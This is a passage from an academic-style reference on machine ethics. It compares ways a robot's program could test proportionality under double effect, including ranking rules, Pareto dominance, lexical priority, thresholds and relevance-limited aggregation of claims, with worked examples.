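Suppose each person's death or rescue is a separate fact and all lives count equally, as Bonnemains and colleagues assume. If one death is proportional to one rescue, killing five people to save one passes EachForOne, because all five deaths can match the same rescue. If it isn't, killing one person to save five fails, because none of the five rescues is enough by itself. EachForOne therefore cannot permit the switch case and forbid its reverse. The same argument applies to OneForEach.

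Bonnemains and colleagues get the expected verdicts on the trolley cases because they treat "five people are alive" as one fact. They then assume that one death is proportional to this fact, and that five deaths are not proportional to one person being alive. These assumptions may well be right, but the modeller has already aggregated five separate people into one highly ranked fact before the test begins. In this example the ranking comes from counting people, which Bonnemains and colleagues criticized Berreby and colleagues for relying on.

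This problem goes deeper than the wording of one rule. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, study how someone could weigh pros and cons using only their order of importance. They begin with two axioms that are common in this kind of reasoning:

- Negligibility: if one good outweighs each of two others, it outweighs both together. If saving a life matters more than preventing a broken leg and more than preventing a bruise, it matters more than preventing both. By repeating the step, it matters more than preventing any number of either.
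- Closeness preservation: if one good is as important as each of two others, it is as important as both together. If saving Ann is as important as saving Ben, and as important as saving Carla, then saving Ann is as important as saving Ben and Carla.

Negligibility is reasonable if the levels are far apart, and Dubois and colleagues assume a big step between one level and the next. Closeness preservation, which they note "does away with the notion of counting", is much harder to accept when the goods are lives. They then extend both axioms to cover pros and cons together, and prove that any complete rule that satisfies the extended axioms and some basic consistency conditions must depend only on the most important items. When the alternative is to do nothing and has no pros or cons, such a rule amounts to EachForOne. A designer who wants the number of people to matter therefore has to give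 up one of the axioms.

### Why OneForEach gives perverse results

OneForEach has the same problem with numbers, and adding a benefit can also wrongly turn a pass into a fail. In the drone dilemma, pursuing the goal would pass if the safe factory were the only good effect, but adding the drone's survival as a second good effect makes it fail.

Adding a harm can instead make a failing act pass. Suppose an act kills one person and prevents one broken leg. It fails OneForEach because the death is not proportional to the leg. If the act also bruises a passer-by, it passes, because the bruise is proportional to the leg and the rule doesn't require the death to be proportional to anything. Bonnemains and colleagues give a similar case, in which someone who pushes the large man in front of the trolley also becomes a murderer. They assume that becoming a murderer is not proportional to saving the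 five, but the push still satisfies OneForEach because the large man's death is proportional to saving them.

OneForEach gives worse results when an act has only good effects or only bad ones. An act that does only good fails because there is no harm to match the good, while an act that does only harm passes because there are no goods that need matching. If a bystander diverts a trolley from an empty track onto a person, the act passes this version of double effect as a whole, provided that the modeller classes moving the switch as neutral. Nothing good comes of the death, so it isn't a means to a good effect.

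Dubois and colleagues set a basic requirement that an option with more pros and fewer cons should never rank lower. EachForOne meets this requirement but OneForEach does not, which seems enough reason to reject OneForEach. Bonnemains and colleagues don't choose between the two rules. They accept that different rules can give different results and suggest that one might use other rules or combine several.

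### Pairing each harm with a different good

One possible repair, original to this reference, is to stop a single good from matching several harms. An act passes if the program can pair every harm with a different good at the same level or higher. To check this, the program sorts the harms and the goods separately from most to least important, then compares the worst harm with the greatest good, the second worst with the second greatest, and so on.

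An act fails if the pairing works only in the other direction, so that each good can be paired with a different harm of at least the same level. If neither pairing works, the case is undecided.

| Act, with each effect on a separate person | EachForOne | OneForEach | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, save five lives | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Kill five, save one life | Passes | Passes | Fails |
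| Kill one and bruise one, prevent one broken leg | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Break one leg, save one life and prevent one bruise | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Bruise two, save one life | Passes | Passes | Undecided |
| Kill one, prevent three broken legs | Fails | Fails | Undecided |

Pairing harms with goods distinguishes the switch case from its reverse without treating the five people as a single fact. Adding a good can never count against an act, nor can adding a harm count in its favour. Under pairing, a harmless rescue passes the proportionality test and a pointless killing fails it.

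The idea has a precedent in the theory of ranking sets of objects, which economists use to study problems such as choosing committees. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, describe Peter Fishburn's method for deciding whether a committee is worth having when some of its members are undesirable. Fishburn starts with a single ranking of how important it is to include or exclude each person. If it is more important to include Ann than to exclude Ben, a committee of the two is desirable. For a larger committee to be desirable, each undesirable member must be paired with a different desirable one who matters at least as much. There must also be either a pair in which the desirable member matters more or a desirable member left over. The method classifies some committees as neither desirable, undesirable nor indifferent, as in the last two rows of the table.

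The undecided cases are a serious weakness of pairing. A paramedic who bruises two people while saving a life plainly acts proportionately, and EachForOne gives that answer. Pairing leaves the case undecided because there are two harms and only one good. A program that forbids undecided acts would stop the paramedic, but one that permits them would also let someone kill a person to prevent three broken legs.

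Pairing also makes the result depend more on how the modeller divides up the facts. In the drone dilemma, pursuing the goal passes because the harm to the civilians pairs with the safe factory. Blocking the missile no longer passes on proportion because it has three harms and one good. Two of those harms, the failed mission and the threatened factory, come from the launcher still being there. If the modeller merged all three harms into one fact at or below the level of the civilians' safety, the act would pass. If the modeller instead split "the civilians are safe" into one fact per civilian, the act would pass with three civilians and be undecided with two.

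### What an order leaves open

The undecided cases are those in which the ranking alone does not settle the total. Suppose a modeller assigns utilities that follow the ranking, with harms and goods at the same level differing only in sign. If each harm can be paired with a different good ranked at least as high, the total can't be negative, because each good at least offsets the harm paired with it and any spare goods add to the total. If no such pairing exists, at some level the harms ranked there or higher outnumber the goods ranked there or higher. The modeller could value all those harms and goods at about 1 in size and everything below them at close to 0, which would make the total negative. The pairing test therefore passes an act only if the total is at least zero under every assignment of utilities that follows the ranking.

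*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) uses a medical example to show that a ranking of outcomes does not determine which treatment is best on average. It compares three treatments using different utility scales, all of which rank the possible outcomes in the same order. On one scale, the treatments average about 4.2, 6 and 5, so the second is best and the first is worst. On another, they average about 6.7, 5 and 5.8, which reverses the order. Other scales with the same ranking of outcomes can put the treatments in any order.

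Dubois and colleagues propose a rule that decides every case. Starting at the most important level, the program cancels each con against one pro of the same level. If any pros or cons remain, they determine the verdict; if none do, the program moves down a level. Dubois and colleagues defend this as a legitimate use of an ordinal scale, because it counts items only within a level and never measures the distance between levels. The rule permits the paramedic's rescue, since the life saved is the only item at the top level, and forbids killing one person to prevent three broken legs. It would also permit breaking a million legs to save one life, because the higher level has absolute priority.

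They prove that this is the only complete and transitive rule that refines the top-items-only rule, ignores items common to both options and keeps the original ranking of single items. They also prove that adding up widely spaced weights gives exactly the same ranking. In a case with ten facts, for example, a modeller could use 10 for a bruise, 100 for a broken leg and 1,000 for a death. A modeller who adopted the rule to avoid utilitarian arithmetic would therefore get the same verdicts as a net-utility test with those utilities.

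Not every ranking is a sum in disguise, however. A modeller could rank whole outcomes directly instead of building them up from single facts. Barberà and colleagues report a ranking of this kind, found by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, in which adding the same item to two sets never changes their order. It involves five items, here called a to e, and includes these four comparisons:

> {b, c, e} ranks above {a, d}
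>
> {a, e} ranks above {b, c}
>
> {c, d} ranks above {b, e}
>
> {b} ranks above {c, e}

Across the four lines, each item appears as often on the left as on the right, so the utilities on the two sides must have equal totals. To match the ranking, the left-hand total would have to be larger, so no utilities can reproduce it. This shows that ordering outcomes is different from summing utilities, but it is of little practical help to a programmer, because twenty true-or-false facts already produce more than a million outcomes to rank.

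Another limit affects every rule that builds up from single facts. Barberà and colleagues point out that the usual conditions in this field assume a lack of complementarity, meaning that an item's contribution doesn't depend on what accompanies it. Harms often violate this assumption. Suppose an act destroys both of one person's eyes and saves one eye for each of two other people. The act passes under pairing because two lost eyes match two saved eyes, even though one person is now blind and the other two would have kept sight in one eye anyway. The modeller can add "this person is blind" as a further, higher-ranked fact, but then the modeller has again decided the result before running the test.

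The best-known impossibility theorem about ranking sets does not rule out ranking sets of effects that all happen together. Kannai and Peleg proved that, with six or more objects, no complete and transitive ranking of sets can satisfy two plausible conditions. One is that adding an object worse than everything in a set makes the set worse. This is reasonable if the objects are possible outcomes and only one of them will happen, because the addition makes a worse outcome possible. But when all the effects happen, adding a small benefit to a large one does not make the set worse. The theorem would matter for a program that had a list of an act's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Even then, the program would not need to rank every possible set, and Maly and Woltran's *Ranking Specific Sets of Objects* examines whether a suitable ranking can exist when only some sets need one.

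### The Pareto-inspired principle

The robot library HERA includes a principle that does not even need a ranking of different harms and goods. The modeller only has to say which facts are good and which are bad. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose criterion favours a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In Lindner and colleagues' version, option A dominates option B if three things are true:

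1. A has every good effect that B has.
2. B has every bad effect that A has.
3. A has a good effect that B lacks, or avoids a bad effect that B has.

The principle permits any option that no alternative dominates. It is separate from the library's double-effect test, but a designer could use it alongside that test or in place of the sum.

The principle works well against pointless harm. In the overloaded boat, the biggest passenger would drown anyway, so throwing him into the sea dominates refraining, and the principle forbids the crew to let everyone drown. It would also forbid a bystander to divert a trolley towards a person when an empty track was available. The 2019 planning model's sum allows that diversion.

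When every option harms someone who would be unharmed under another, the principle usually does not rule out any of them. This is why it permits both options in the switch case, and it would also permit both if the trolley were heading for one person and the bystander could divert it towards five. In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. The principle permits both lying and honesty, because lying avoids his ill health and honesty avoids giving him a false belief.

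Under the Pareto-inspired principle, the size of a harm makes no difference. In the toy problem, suppose cake and death are both bad, and the robot must either bake a cake or kill three people. Utilitarianism permits only the baking, and double effect forbids both acts. The Pareto-inspired principle permits both, since killing the three people avoids a bad cake. Even after the robot has seen someone condemn a death, its confidence that the killing is permissible is 0.36 under this principle and 0.2 under the other two.

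The principle also compares facts one at a time, whereas Pareto's criterion compares how well off each person is overall. Suppose a robot can pull a drowning swimmer out of the water only by tearing his coat. The swimmer would be far better off alive with a torn coat, so Pareto's criterion favours the rescue. In HERA, if the modeller lists the torn coat as a bad effect, the rescue has a bad effect that doing nothing lacks, so neither option dominates the other and the robot may leave him to drown. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not represent the people affected, and that a principle therefore cannot take into account whether someone who suffers a harm also receives a benefit that makes up for it.

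## The view that some goods take absolute priority

Dubois and colleagues' level-by-level rule gives lives lexical priority over broken legs, so no number of legs outweighs a life. The philosopher John Rawls coined the term, and the idea works like alphabetical order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. As a proportionality test, it works down the ranks from the top:

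1. For the highest rank, the program takes the total if the agent acts and subtracts the total if the agent does nothing.
2. If the result is positive, the act passes. If it is negative, the act fails. In both cases the program stops.
3. If the result is zero, the program repeats the comparison one rank down.

If lives take absolute priority over property, diverting the trolley passes the proportionality test however much property it destroys, because it leaves five people alive instead of one. Killing one person to save a warehouse fails, however valuable the warehouse is. Wrecking a car to save the warehouse affects no lives, so the program compares the value of the car with that of the warehouse.

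### Why no amount of convenience seems enough

Suppose a power company can spare its customers a minute's blackout by rerouting the current, but this will electrocute a worker as a side effect. If a death is worth −1,000,000 and each customer's minute of power is worth +1, a net-utility test with a baseline permits the rerouting once there are 1,000,001 customers. Assigning a higher value to a life only increases the number of customers required. A supporter of lexical priority says no number would be enough. This fits Mangan's demand for a grave reason, because avoiding a minute's blackout seems a trivial reason for causing a death, however many people share the benefit.

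Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses the same judgement through the claim that no number of short, mild headaches could justify taking an innocent life. Smith reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson called this "obviously true" and that others treat it as part of common-sense morality, although Alastair Norcross has argued against it.

Absolute priorities are common in ethics. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Michael Huemer (2010) cites Kant's view that people must always keep their promises and Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. But these views prohibit certain kinds of act, as the means condition does. A lexical proportionality test applies the same strictness to side effects, which are much harder to avoid.

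### Fields of value

Bonnemains and colleagues use a ranking close to lexical priority for facts that are hard to compare directly. They assign each fact to a field, such as humans or property, and rank the fields. If humans rank above property, any good fact about humans is better than any good fact about property, and any bad fact about humans is worse than any bad fact about property.

In the drone dilemma, they apply this ranking only in their utilitarian test, which compares the two decisions' good effects, then their bad effects. Without the fields, the test does not settle whether to block the missile or pursue the goal. With them, the civilians' safety outranks the drone, the mission and the factory, so only blocking the missile is acceptable.

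Their double-effect test doesn't use the fields, so harm to the civilians can count as proportional to the factory's safety. The field ranking compares goods with goods and harms with harms, while proportionality compares a harm with a good, so the two don't formally contradict each other. But if the civilians' safety matters more than any factory, it is hard to see how saving a factory could justify harming them.

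If the field ranking applied to both tests, no harm to humans could be proportional to a good in the property field. Pursuing the goal would then fail under EachForOne as well as OneForEach. Blocking the missile would still violate the means condition, so double effect would forbid both decisions under either rule.

A modeller could defend the original verdict on the grounds that an ammunition factory may protect people in wartime. But the model should then include that protection as a fact in the human field. The program would have to compare harm to some people with protection for others, and that comparison cannot be made by ranking the fields.

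Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking could lead to questionable conclusions, since a higher-ranked field outweighs a lower one "whatever the magnitude of facts". For example, a bruise to one civilian would outweigh the whole factory. Fields sort facts by subject rather than severity, so they are cruder than a ranking of bruises, broken legs and deaths.

### Ordering plans by their worst violations

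Another version comes from research on unmanned aircraft. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster published a method that orders plans by the worst ethical concern each one violates. As Dennis explains in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, the program compares two plans by setting aside any concern that both violate and looking at the most serious violation left in each. The plan with the more serious violation is worse. If the violations are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

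An earlier paper by the same group, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, ranks harm to people as the most serious violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself and damage to property. Each scenario then has its own more specific list. The aircraft uses the ordering only when its normal plans, which obey the rules of the air, are unavailable or have failed. In one scenario it is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. A higher number means a more serious violation:

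| Landing site | Concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst option because it has the only violation at level 5. The other two sites both endanger infrastructure and break the low-flying rule, so these violations cancel out. The field with power lines also endangers objects on the ground, so the aircraft lands on the road.

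This ordering is easy to verify. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, on a scenario in which another aircraft keeps approaching head-on. They proved that the agent violates a concern only if every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Checking each property took less than half a minute.

However, the program records only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. Suppose the aircraft could land in a crowd of 100 people or in a field with one person and a fence. Both plans violate the concern about people, so the program compares them only on property. It lands the aircraft in the crowd to spare the fence, even though lexical priority is supposed to stop property from determining the choice between one life and a hundred.

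Adding a rank for numbers would fix this. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make sequences of decisions, includes a chain of priorities that puts avoiding personal harm to humans first and minimising the number of humans harmed second, followed by similar priorities for animals and then robots. An agent following this chain would choose the field with the fence. The chain also includes something like the means condition. If pushing the large man counts as personal harm and diverting the trolley doesn't, the agent would divert the trolley but refuse to push, however many people the push would save.

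Lindner and colleagues object that the 2016 ordering has a deontological flavour but is consequentialist, because it judges plans by their ultimate consequences. They add that it doesn't distinguish harm in general from harm used as a means. They are mostly right, although a few of the aircraft's concerns are about conduct, such as the rule to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. A plan that used someone's body to stop the aircraft would violate the same concern as one that hit a bystander. Absolute priority doesn't make a theory deontological either. Huemer points out that lexical priority has consequentialist versions, including the view many readers attribute to John Stuart Mill, that intellectual pleasures are better than any amount of merely sensory pleasure. A lexical test therefore needs a separate means condition, just as a test that sums good and bad effects does.

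### When large weights give the same verdicts

The weights that reproduce Dubois and colleagues' rule work only because the number of facts is limited. Suppose no decision ever involves more than 1,000 lesser goods, worth 1 each, and a life is worth 1,001. An act that costs one life and secures all the lesser goods scores

> −1,001 + 1,000 = −1

and fails. An act that saves one life and sacrifices all of them scores +1 and passes. If the act makes no difference to the number of lives, the lesser goods decide. These are exactly the verdicts of the lexical test.

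If the number of lesser goods has no upper limit, no finite weight can give a life absolute priority over them. If a life is worth 1,001 and each lesser good is worth 1, then 1,002 lesser goods outweigh the life, and a larger weight only raises the number required. A program's model always contains a finite number of facts, so its designer can find weights that work for that model. But if a household robot's model later grows from 1,000 conveniences to 5,000, the old weights would let it trade a life for conveniences.

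Weights also fail if effects on the top rank can be arbitrarily small. If an act causes a ten-thousandth of the top-ranked harm, a weight of 1,001 makes the loss only about 0.1, and one lesser good outweighs it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) cites the general result that if two goods each vary continuously between 0 and 1, no single number can reproduce their lexicographic order. Each level of the higher good would need its own separate stretch of the number line to hold the levels of the lower good. Each stretch would contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of the higher good than there are fractions, so the stretches cannot all fit on the line.

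If death has a utility of minus infinity, the utility of diverting the trolley is undefined, because it combines minus infinity for the death with plus infinity for the rescues. Different risks of death also become equally bad by the usual measure, expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Smith describes a doctor who can treat a fatal disease with any of three medicines, whose chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. All three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility gives no reason to choose the safest. Smith avoids this by keeping a separate number for each rank. The medicines then score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on lives, and the third is best.

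Smith also considers making each additional headache count for less. If the first counts as 1, the second as ½ and the third as ¼, the total never reaches 2, so a death worth −2 is worse than any number of headaches. But the tenth person's headache would then count 1/512 as much as the first person's, even though it hurts just as much.

### When slight effects override everything else

The main objection to lexical priority is that any effect on the top rank, however slight, outweighs everything below it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot told to take the car and fetch a coffee. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gave "don't kill" absolute priority might refuse. Almost every act slightly changes somebody's chance of dying, so two options would rarely tie on lives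 and the lower ranks would rarely matter. The test would approve demolishing every museum in a city to reduce one person's risk of death by one in a billion.

One reply is to make the ranks coarser. A modeller could reserve the top rank for deaths and permanent injuries and rank bruises with property, so that a bruise no longer outranks a factory. Small risks of death need a different fix, such as treating two plans as tied on lives if their risks differ by less than one percentage point. But such ties can leave a program with no best plan. Suppose plans A, B and C carry risks of 0%, 0.8% and 1.6%, and each saves more property than the one before. B beats A on property and C beats B on property, but A beats C on lives. Fixed bands, such as 0–1% and 1–2%, avoid this cycle, but they put risks of 0.99% and 1.01% in different bands, so a tiny difference in risk can again override everything else.

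Another reply is to ignore risks below a minimum probability. Chad Lee-Stronach takes this approach in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), leaving outcomes out of the model if their probability is too low. Smith prefers to keep them in the model and ignore them only in the calculation, because new evidence can make them matter. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the minimum is 0.001. The program ignores the third. If the agent then learns that the first outcome won't happen, the probability of the third rises to 0.01, ten times the minimum. The program can now include the third outcome in the calculation, which it couldn't do if it had deleted that outcome from the model.

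A minimum also makes the verdict depend on how the modeller divides up the risks. If a drive could kill someone in ten different ways, each with a probability just below the minimum, a program that lists them separately would ignore them all. Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), argue that the same problem arises across acts, as does Huemer. Suppose the minimum is 1% and two useful acts each carry an independent 0.9% risk of killing someone. Each is permissible alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, so a program that judges whole plans would forbid the pair. Huemer considers limiting the total risk of a series of acts instead, but objects that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system, because a large enough number of careful trials will almost certainly convict someone innocent.

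Huemer also asks whether double effect solves this problem. If the absolute prohibition covers only intended harm, a pilot who is unsure whether the bombs will kill civilians may still be certain of not intending to kill them. Huemer doubts that this works, partly because an agent who intends to harm someone may not know whether that person is innocent. Even if it did, it couldn't help a lexical proportionality test, because that test applies to harms the agent doesn't intend.

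Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. Each reason has a finite weight, and a reason that applies with probability *p* counts for *p* times its weight. The robot can then fetch the coffee, but enough headaches would outweigh a death.

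## The view that the good must pass a threshold

If weights are finite and nothing has absolute priority, simply summing good and harm can justify a death even when the act does barely more good than harm. A threshold test is stricter, but it still lets a large enough good justify a grave harm.

### Margins, ratios and relevance limits

Let G be the good an act does and H the harm, both written as positive numbers, with doing nothing as the baseline. A designer can require a fixed margin, m:

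> G − H > m

or a minimum ratio, k:

> G ≥ k × H

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's γ is a margin. A relevance limit works differently, because it decides whose gains and losses enter the totals at all. Philosophers call a person's stake in a decision a claim, and under a relevance limit a claim of strength s counts only if

> s ≥ r × s*

Here s* is the strongest claim that competes with it, and r is a fraction such as one tenth. The test then adds up the claims that count on each side and favours the side with the larger total.

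Suppose one act saves two people but kills one, and another saves 1,001 but kills 1,000. If each life counts as 1, the good exceeds the harm by a margin of 1 in both cases, so a fixed minimum margin would permit both acts or forbid both. The ratios of good to harm are 2 and 1.001, so a minimum ratio of 1.5 would permit only the first. A designer who thinks killing 1,000 people requires a larger margin than killing one therefore needs a minimum ratio, or a minimum margin that grows with the harm.

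A ratio also handles long horizons better. Lasting effects can exceed any fixed γ if the horizon is long enough, but the good and the harm build up together, so the ratio in the second case stays close to 1.001. A margin also gives the wrong result for small acts. If m is half a life, a nurse may not put a plaster on a graze, even though this does a little good and no harm. A ratio permits any harmless benefit, because k times zero harm is zero.

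The results of both tests depend on how the modeller divides up the acts. If the required margin is 5, a rescue that saves two people and kills one has a margin of 1 and fails, but a single plan containing ten such rescues has a margin of 10 and passes. A ratio test gives the same result for each rescue and for the plan, but it can pass a bad act that is combined with a good one. If the required ratio k is 3, an act that saves one person and kills two fails. If that act is combined with one that saves ten and kills one, the totals are 11 saved and 3 killed, which pass.

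Another weakness of a ratio is that its result can depend on whether the modeller enters good and harm separately or as a net figure. Suppose an operation does a patient 10 points of good and 4 points of harm. With k at 3, the operation fails if the modeller enters both numbers but passes if the modeller enters a net benefit of 6 and no harm, even though the margin is 6 in both cases.

### A higher threshold for using people

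Traditional double effect forbids using harm as a means, however much good would follow. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version that distinguishes direct from indirect harmful agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and it harms them. All other harmful agency is indirect. Quinn held that direct agency is harder to justify because it treats victims as available for the agent's purposes. But enough benefit can still justify it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

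This turns double effect into a test with two thresholds. Quinn gives no numbers, but the idea is easy to write as a pair of ratios, with k₂ greater than k₁:

> Indirect agency: G ≥ k₁ × H
>
> Direct agency: G ≥ k₂ × H

If k₁ is 2 and k₂ is 100, a bystander may divert the trolley to save five people even though this kills one, since 5 is more than 2. Pushing the large man is impermissible if it saves five people but permissible if it saves 100. The means condition now only determines which ratio applies and does not by itself rule out the push.

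Juno was the program that would not turn on the lights in a burning house because they used electricity. The two-threshold version would have permitted it to do so. Quinn's higher threshold protects victims, and using electricity has no victim, so the lower ratio applies and a benefit of 10 easily justifies a bad effect of 1.

It also reduces the problem of closeness. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) discusses a pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. The pilot needs the civilians only to appear dead until the surrender, so a narrow reading of "means" would class their deaths as a side effect. Quinn doesn't have to settle whether the pilot intends the deaths, because the pilot intends the explosion to strike the civilians, and that kills them. Likewise, the large man's death falls under the higher threshold even if a modeller uses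 separate facts for "he is on the track" and "he is dead".

McMahan considers Quinn's proposal the most promising available but finds that it counts too many acts as direct agency. Suppose someone asks an uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows, knowing there is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, and it does. The request deliberately involved him and led to his death, so it seems to count as direct agency. So does summoning someone for jury duty, which restricts that person's liberty.

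Quinn answers that the stricter standard applies only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. That excuses the request and the summons. But as McMahan points out, it also excuses a relative who sends the uncle out hoping that lightning will strike him and leave the relative his fortune. Asking someone to close a car window violates no right. The act, the risk and the death are the same in both stories, so a program that chose between k₁ and k₂ from a causal model alone would have to treat the two relatives alike.

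The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina generalize the approach to other moral constraints, such as those against lying or breaking promises. They propose adding constraints to economic analysis through threshold functions, which state how much net benefit an act must produce before it may infringe a constraint. A simple function of this kind is

> G − H > a + b × H

The threshold can also combine a fixed margin with a ratio, by requiring the good minus the bad to exceed a plus b times the bad. If b is 0, the good must exceed the bad by more than a. If a is 0, the ratio of good to bad must be above 1 + b. With a at 2 and b at 1, saving five people at the cost of one passes, because the surplus of 4 is more than 3. Saving two at the cost of one fails, and so does saving 1,001 at the cost of 1,000, because the surplus is only 1 and would have to be more than 1,002. A designer could choose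 larger values of a and b for killing than for lying. One doubt about such formulas is that moral judgements may change in jumps, which a smooth formula would miss. Another is that an agent who consults a formula each time is no longer following a rule in the ordinary sense.

### Whether any cut-off is arbitrary

Threshold deontology is the view that acts such as killing or torturing an innocent person are wrong even when they would save a few others, but become permissible, or even required, when enough lives are at risk. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Larry Alexander (2000) calls the number of lives at which this happens the Threshold. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes Alexander's basic worry that thresholds are ad hoc and arbitrary, added by a theory "desperate to avoid otherwise devastating counterexamples".

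If the threshold were 1,000 lives, killing one person to save 999 would be wrong, but killing one to save 1,000 would be permissible. Adding a thousandth person to those saved would therefore make the killing permissible, although saving that person alone would not justify it.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* replies that the charge depends on how one understands deontology. A threshold contradicts a constraint that is an absolute bar, but if the constraint is a very strong reason against killing, it's no surprise that enough good can outweigh it. This explains why there might be a threshold, but not why it should be 1,000 instead of 900.

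A defender can answer that the threshold is vague, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. Three lives may clearly be too few and a million clearly enough, with no precise boundary between them. A program needs precise numbers, but it could have two. It might refuse to kill one person to save fewer than 100, permit the killing to save more than 10,000, and refer anything in between to a human. Both numbers would still be somewhat arbitrary, but a human would decide the difficult cases.

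Alexander's objection seems stronger against a philosopher who believes in a true threshold than against an engineer who needs a workable one. Lawmakers choose speed limits without believing that driving becomes wrong at exactly 50 kilometres an hour. A plain sum has an obvious rationale for its cut-off at zero, but the utilities it adds up may also be arbitrary.

### Claims too small to count

In the case of the worker and the blackout, a higher margin or ratio, like a higher value for a life, only raises the number of customers needed to justify the death. On the relevance view, no number of customers can justify it, because a minute of power is too small a claim to count against a life.

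The philosopher Frances Kamm defends a Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, on which some gains and losses are too small to affect a decision when other people have much more at stake. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, worked out a fuller version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five parts:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy them together.
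3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The agent should satisfy the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

On this view, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but preventing headaches never can. Absolute priority for lives would rule out both trades, and a plain sum would permit both. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) reports an online survey in which 64% of 532 respondents gave the two answers that fit the relevance view, and 4% gave the answers that fit a plain sum. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the result is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

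Voorhoeve bases the limit on what people may do for themselves. Someone who is about to become paraplegic may use their own medicine to prevent it, even if the medicine could save a stranger's life, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. A claim is relevant if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

Voorhoeve designed the view for public decisions about whom to help when every harm has natural causes. To use it for double effect, a designer would have to treat the interests of the person the act harms as a competing claim. The designer would also still need the other conditions of double effect. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that believing an agent should save many people instead of one doesn't commit anyone to believing that the agent may kill the one to save them.

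### A cycle of three choices

The relevance view can produce a cycle. Suppose a death counts as 100, a lost leg as 20 and a lost finger as 3, and a claim is relevant if it is at least one tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it. An agent can help only one of three groups:

- Six legs outweigh a life. A leg is relevant to a life, because 20 is more than 10, and six legs total 120.
- 41 fingers outweigh six legs. A finger is relevant to a leg, because 3 is more than 2, and 41 fingers total 123.
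- A life outweighs 41 fingers. A finger is not relevant to a life, because 3 is less than 10, so the fingers count for nothing.

A program that compared the options two at a time could choose any of the three, depending on which pair it compared first. If it starts with the life and the legs, it chooses the legs, then replaces them with the fingers. If it starts with the legs and the fingers, it chooses the fingers, then replaces them with the life. If it starts with the fingers and the life, it chooses the life, then replaces it with the legs.

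Considering all three options together avoids the loop. The life is then the strongest claim, so the fingers don't count and the agent saves the legs. But if the dying person is no longer there, the fingers count again and outweigh the legs. The dying person's presence therefore changes which of the other two groups the agent saves, even though the agent wouldn't save the dying person.

Kamm and Voorhoeve defend this result by appealing to respect. Letting someone die to save fingers would disrespect that person, but letting someone die to save enough legs would not. So "save the fingers" and "save the fingers while someone dies" are different options, and a consistent agent may treat them differently. Tomlin finds this kind of reply convincing, and notes that even a utilitarian can get a cycle from pairwise choices. If three candidates are competing for a prize, and one would be miserable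 only about losing to a particular rival, the best choices in each pair can form a cycle. *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera, 2017) argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the cycle fails.

### When each group has claims of different strengths

Tomlin raises a different problem, which is that "the strongest competing claim" is ambiguous when a group contains claims of different strengths. The standard examples avoid this because all the claims within each side are identical, as with one death against many headaches. In a mixed group, a program could compare each claim with the strongest claim on either side, or only with the strongest claim on the opposite side. Tomlin argues that both methods go wrong, and the values from the cycle are enough to show how.

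Suppose a lifeboat is heading to save 41 people from each losing a finger, rather than six people from each losing a leg. The crew then learns that someone with the first group is dying. If the program compares every claim with the strongest claim on either side, the fingers are now irrelevant. The first group's total falls from 123 to 100, while the second group's stays at 120. In Tomlin's version of the story, the crew's ethics adviser tells them to turn the boat around, because finding a dying person in the first group has made that group less worth saving.

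Comparing each claim only with those on the opposite side keeps the lifeboat on course but fails in other cases. Suppose one group contains a dying person and the other contains six people who will each lose a leg, and the second group wins by 120 to 100. Now add seven people who will each lose a finger to the first group and a billion such people to the second. The seven fingers count because they are compared with legs, while the billion don't because they are compared with a life. The first group's total rises to 121 and it now wins, although the second gained far more people with exactly the same injury. The appeal to respect cannot justify this result, because it was already acceptable to let the dying person die in order to save the legs.

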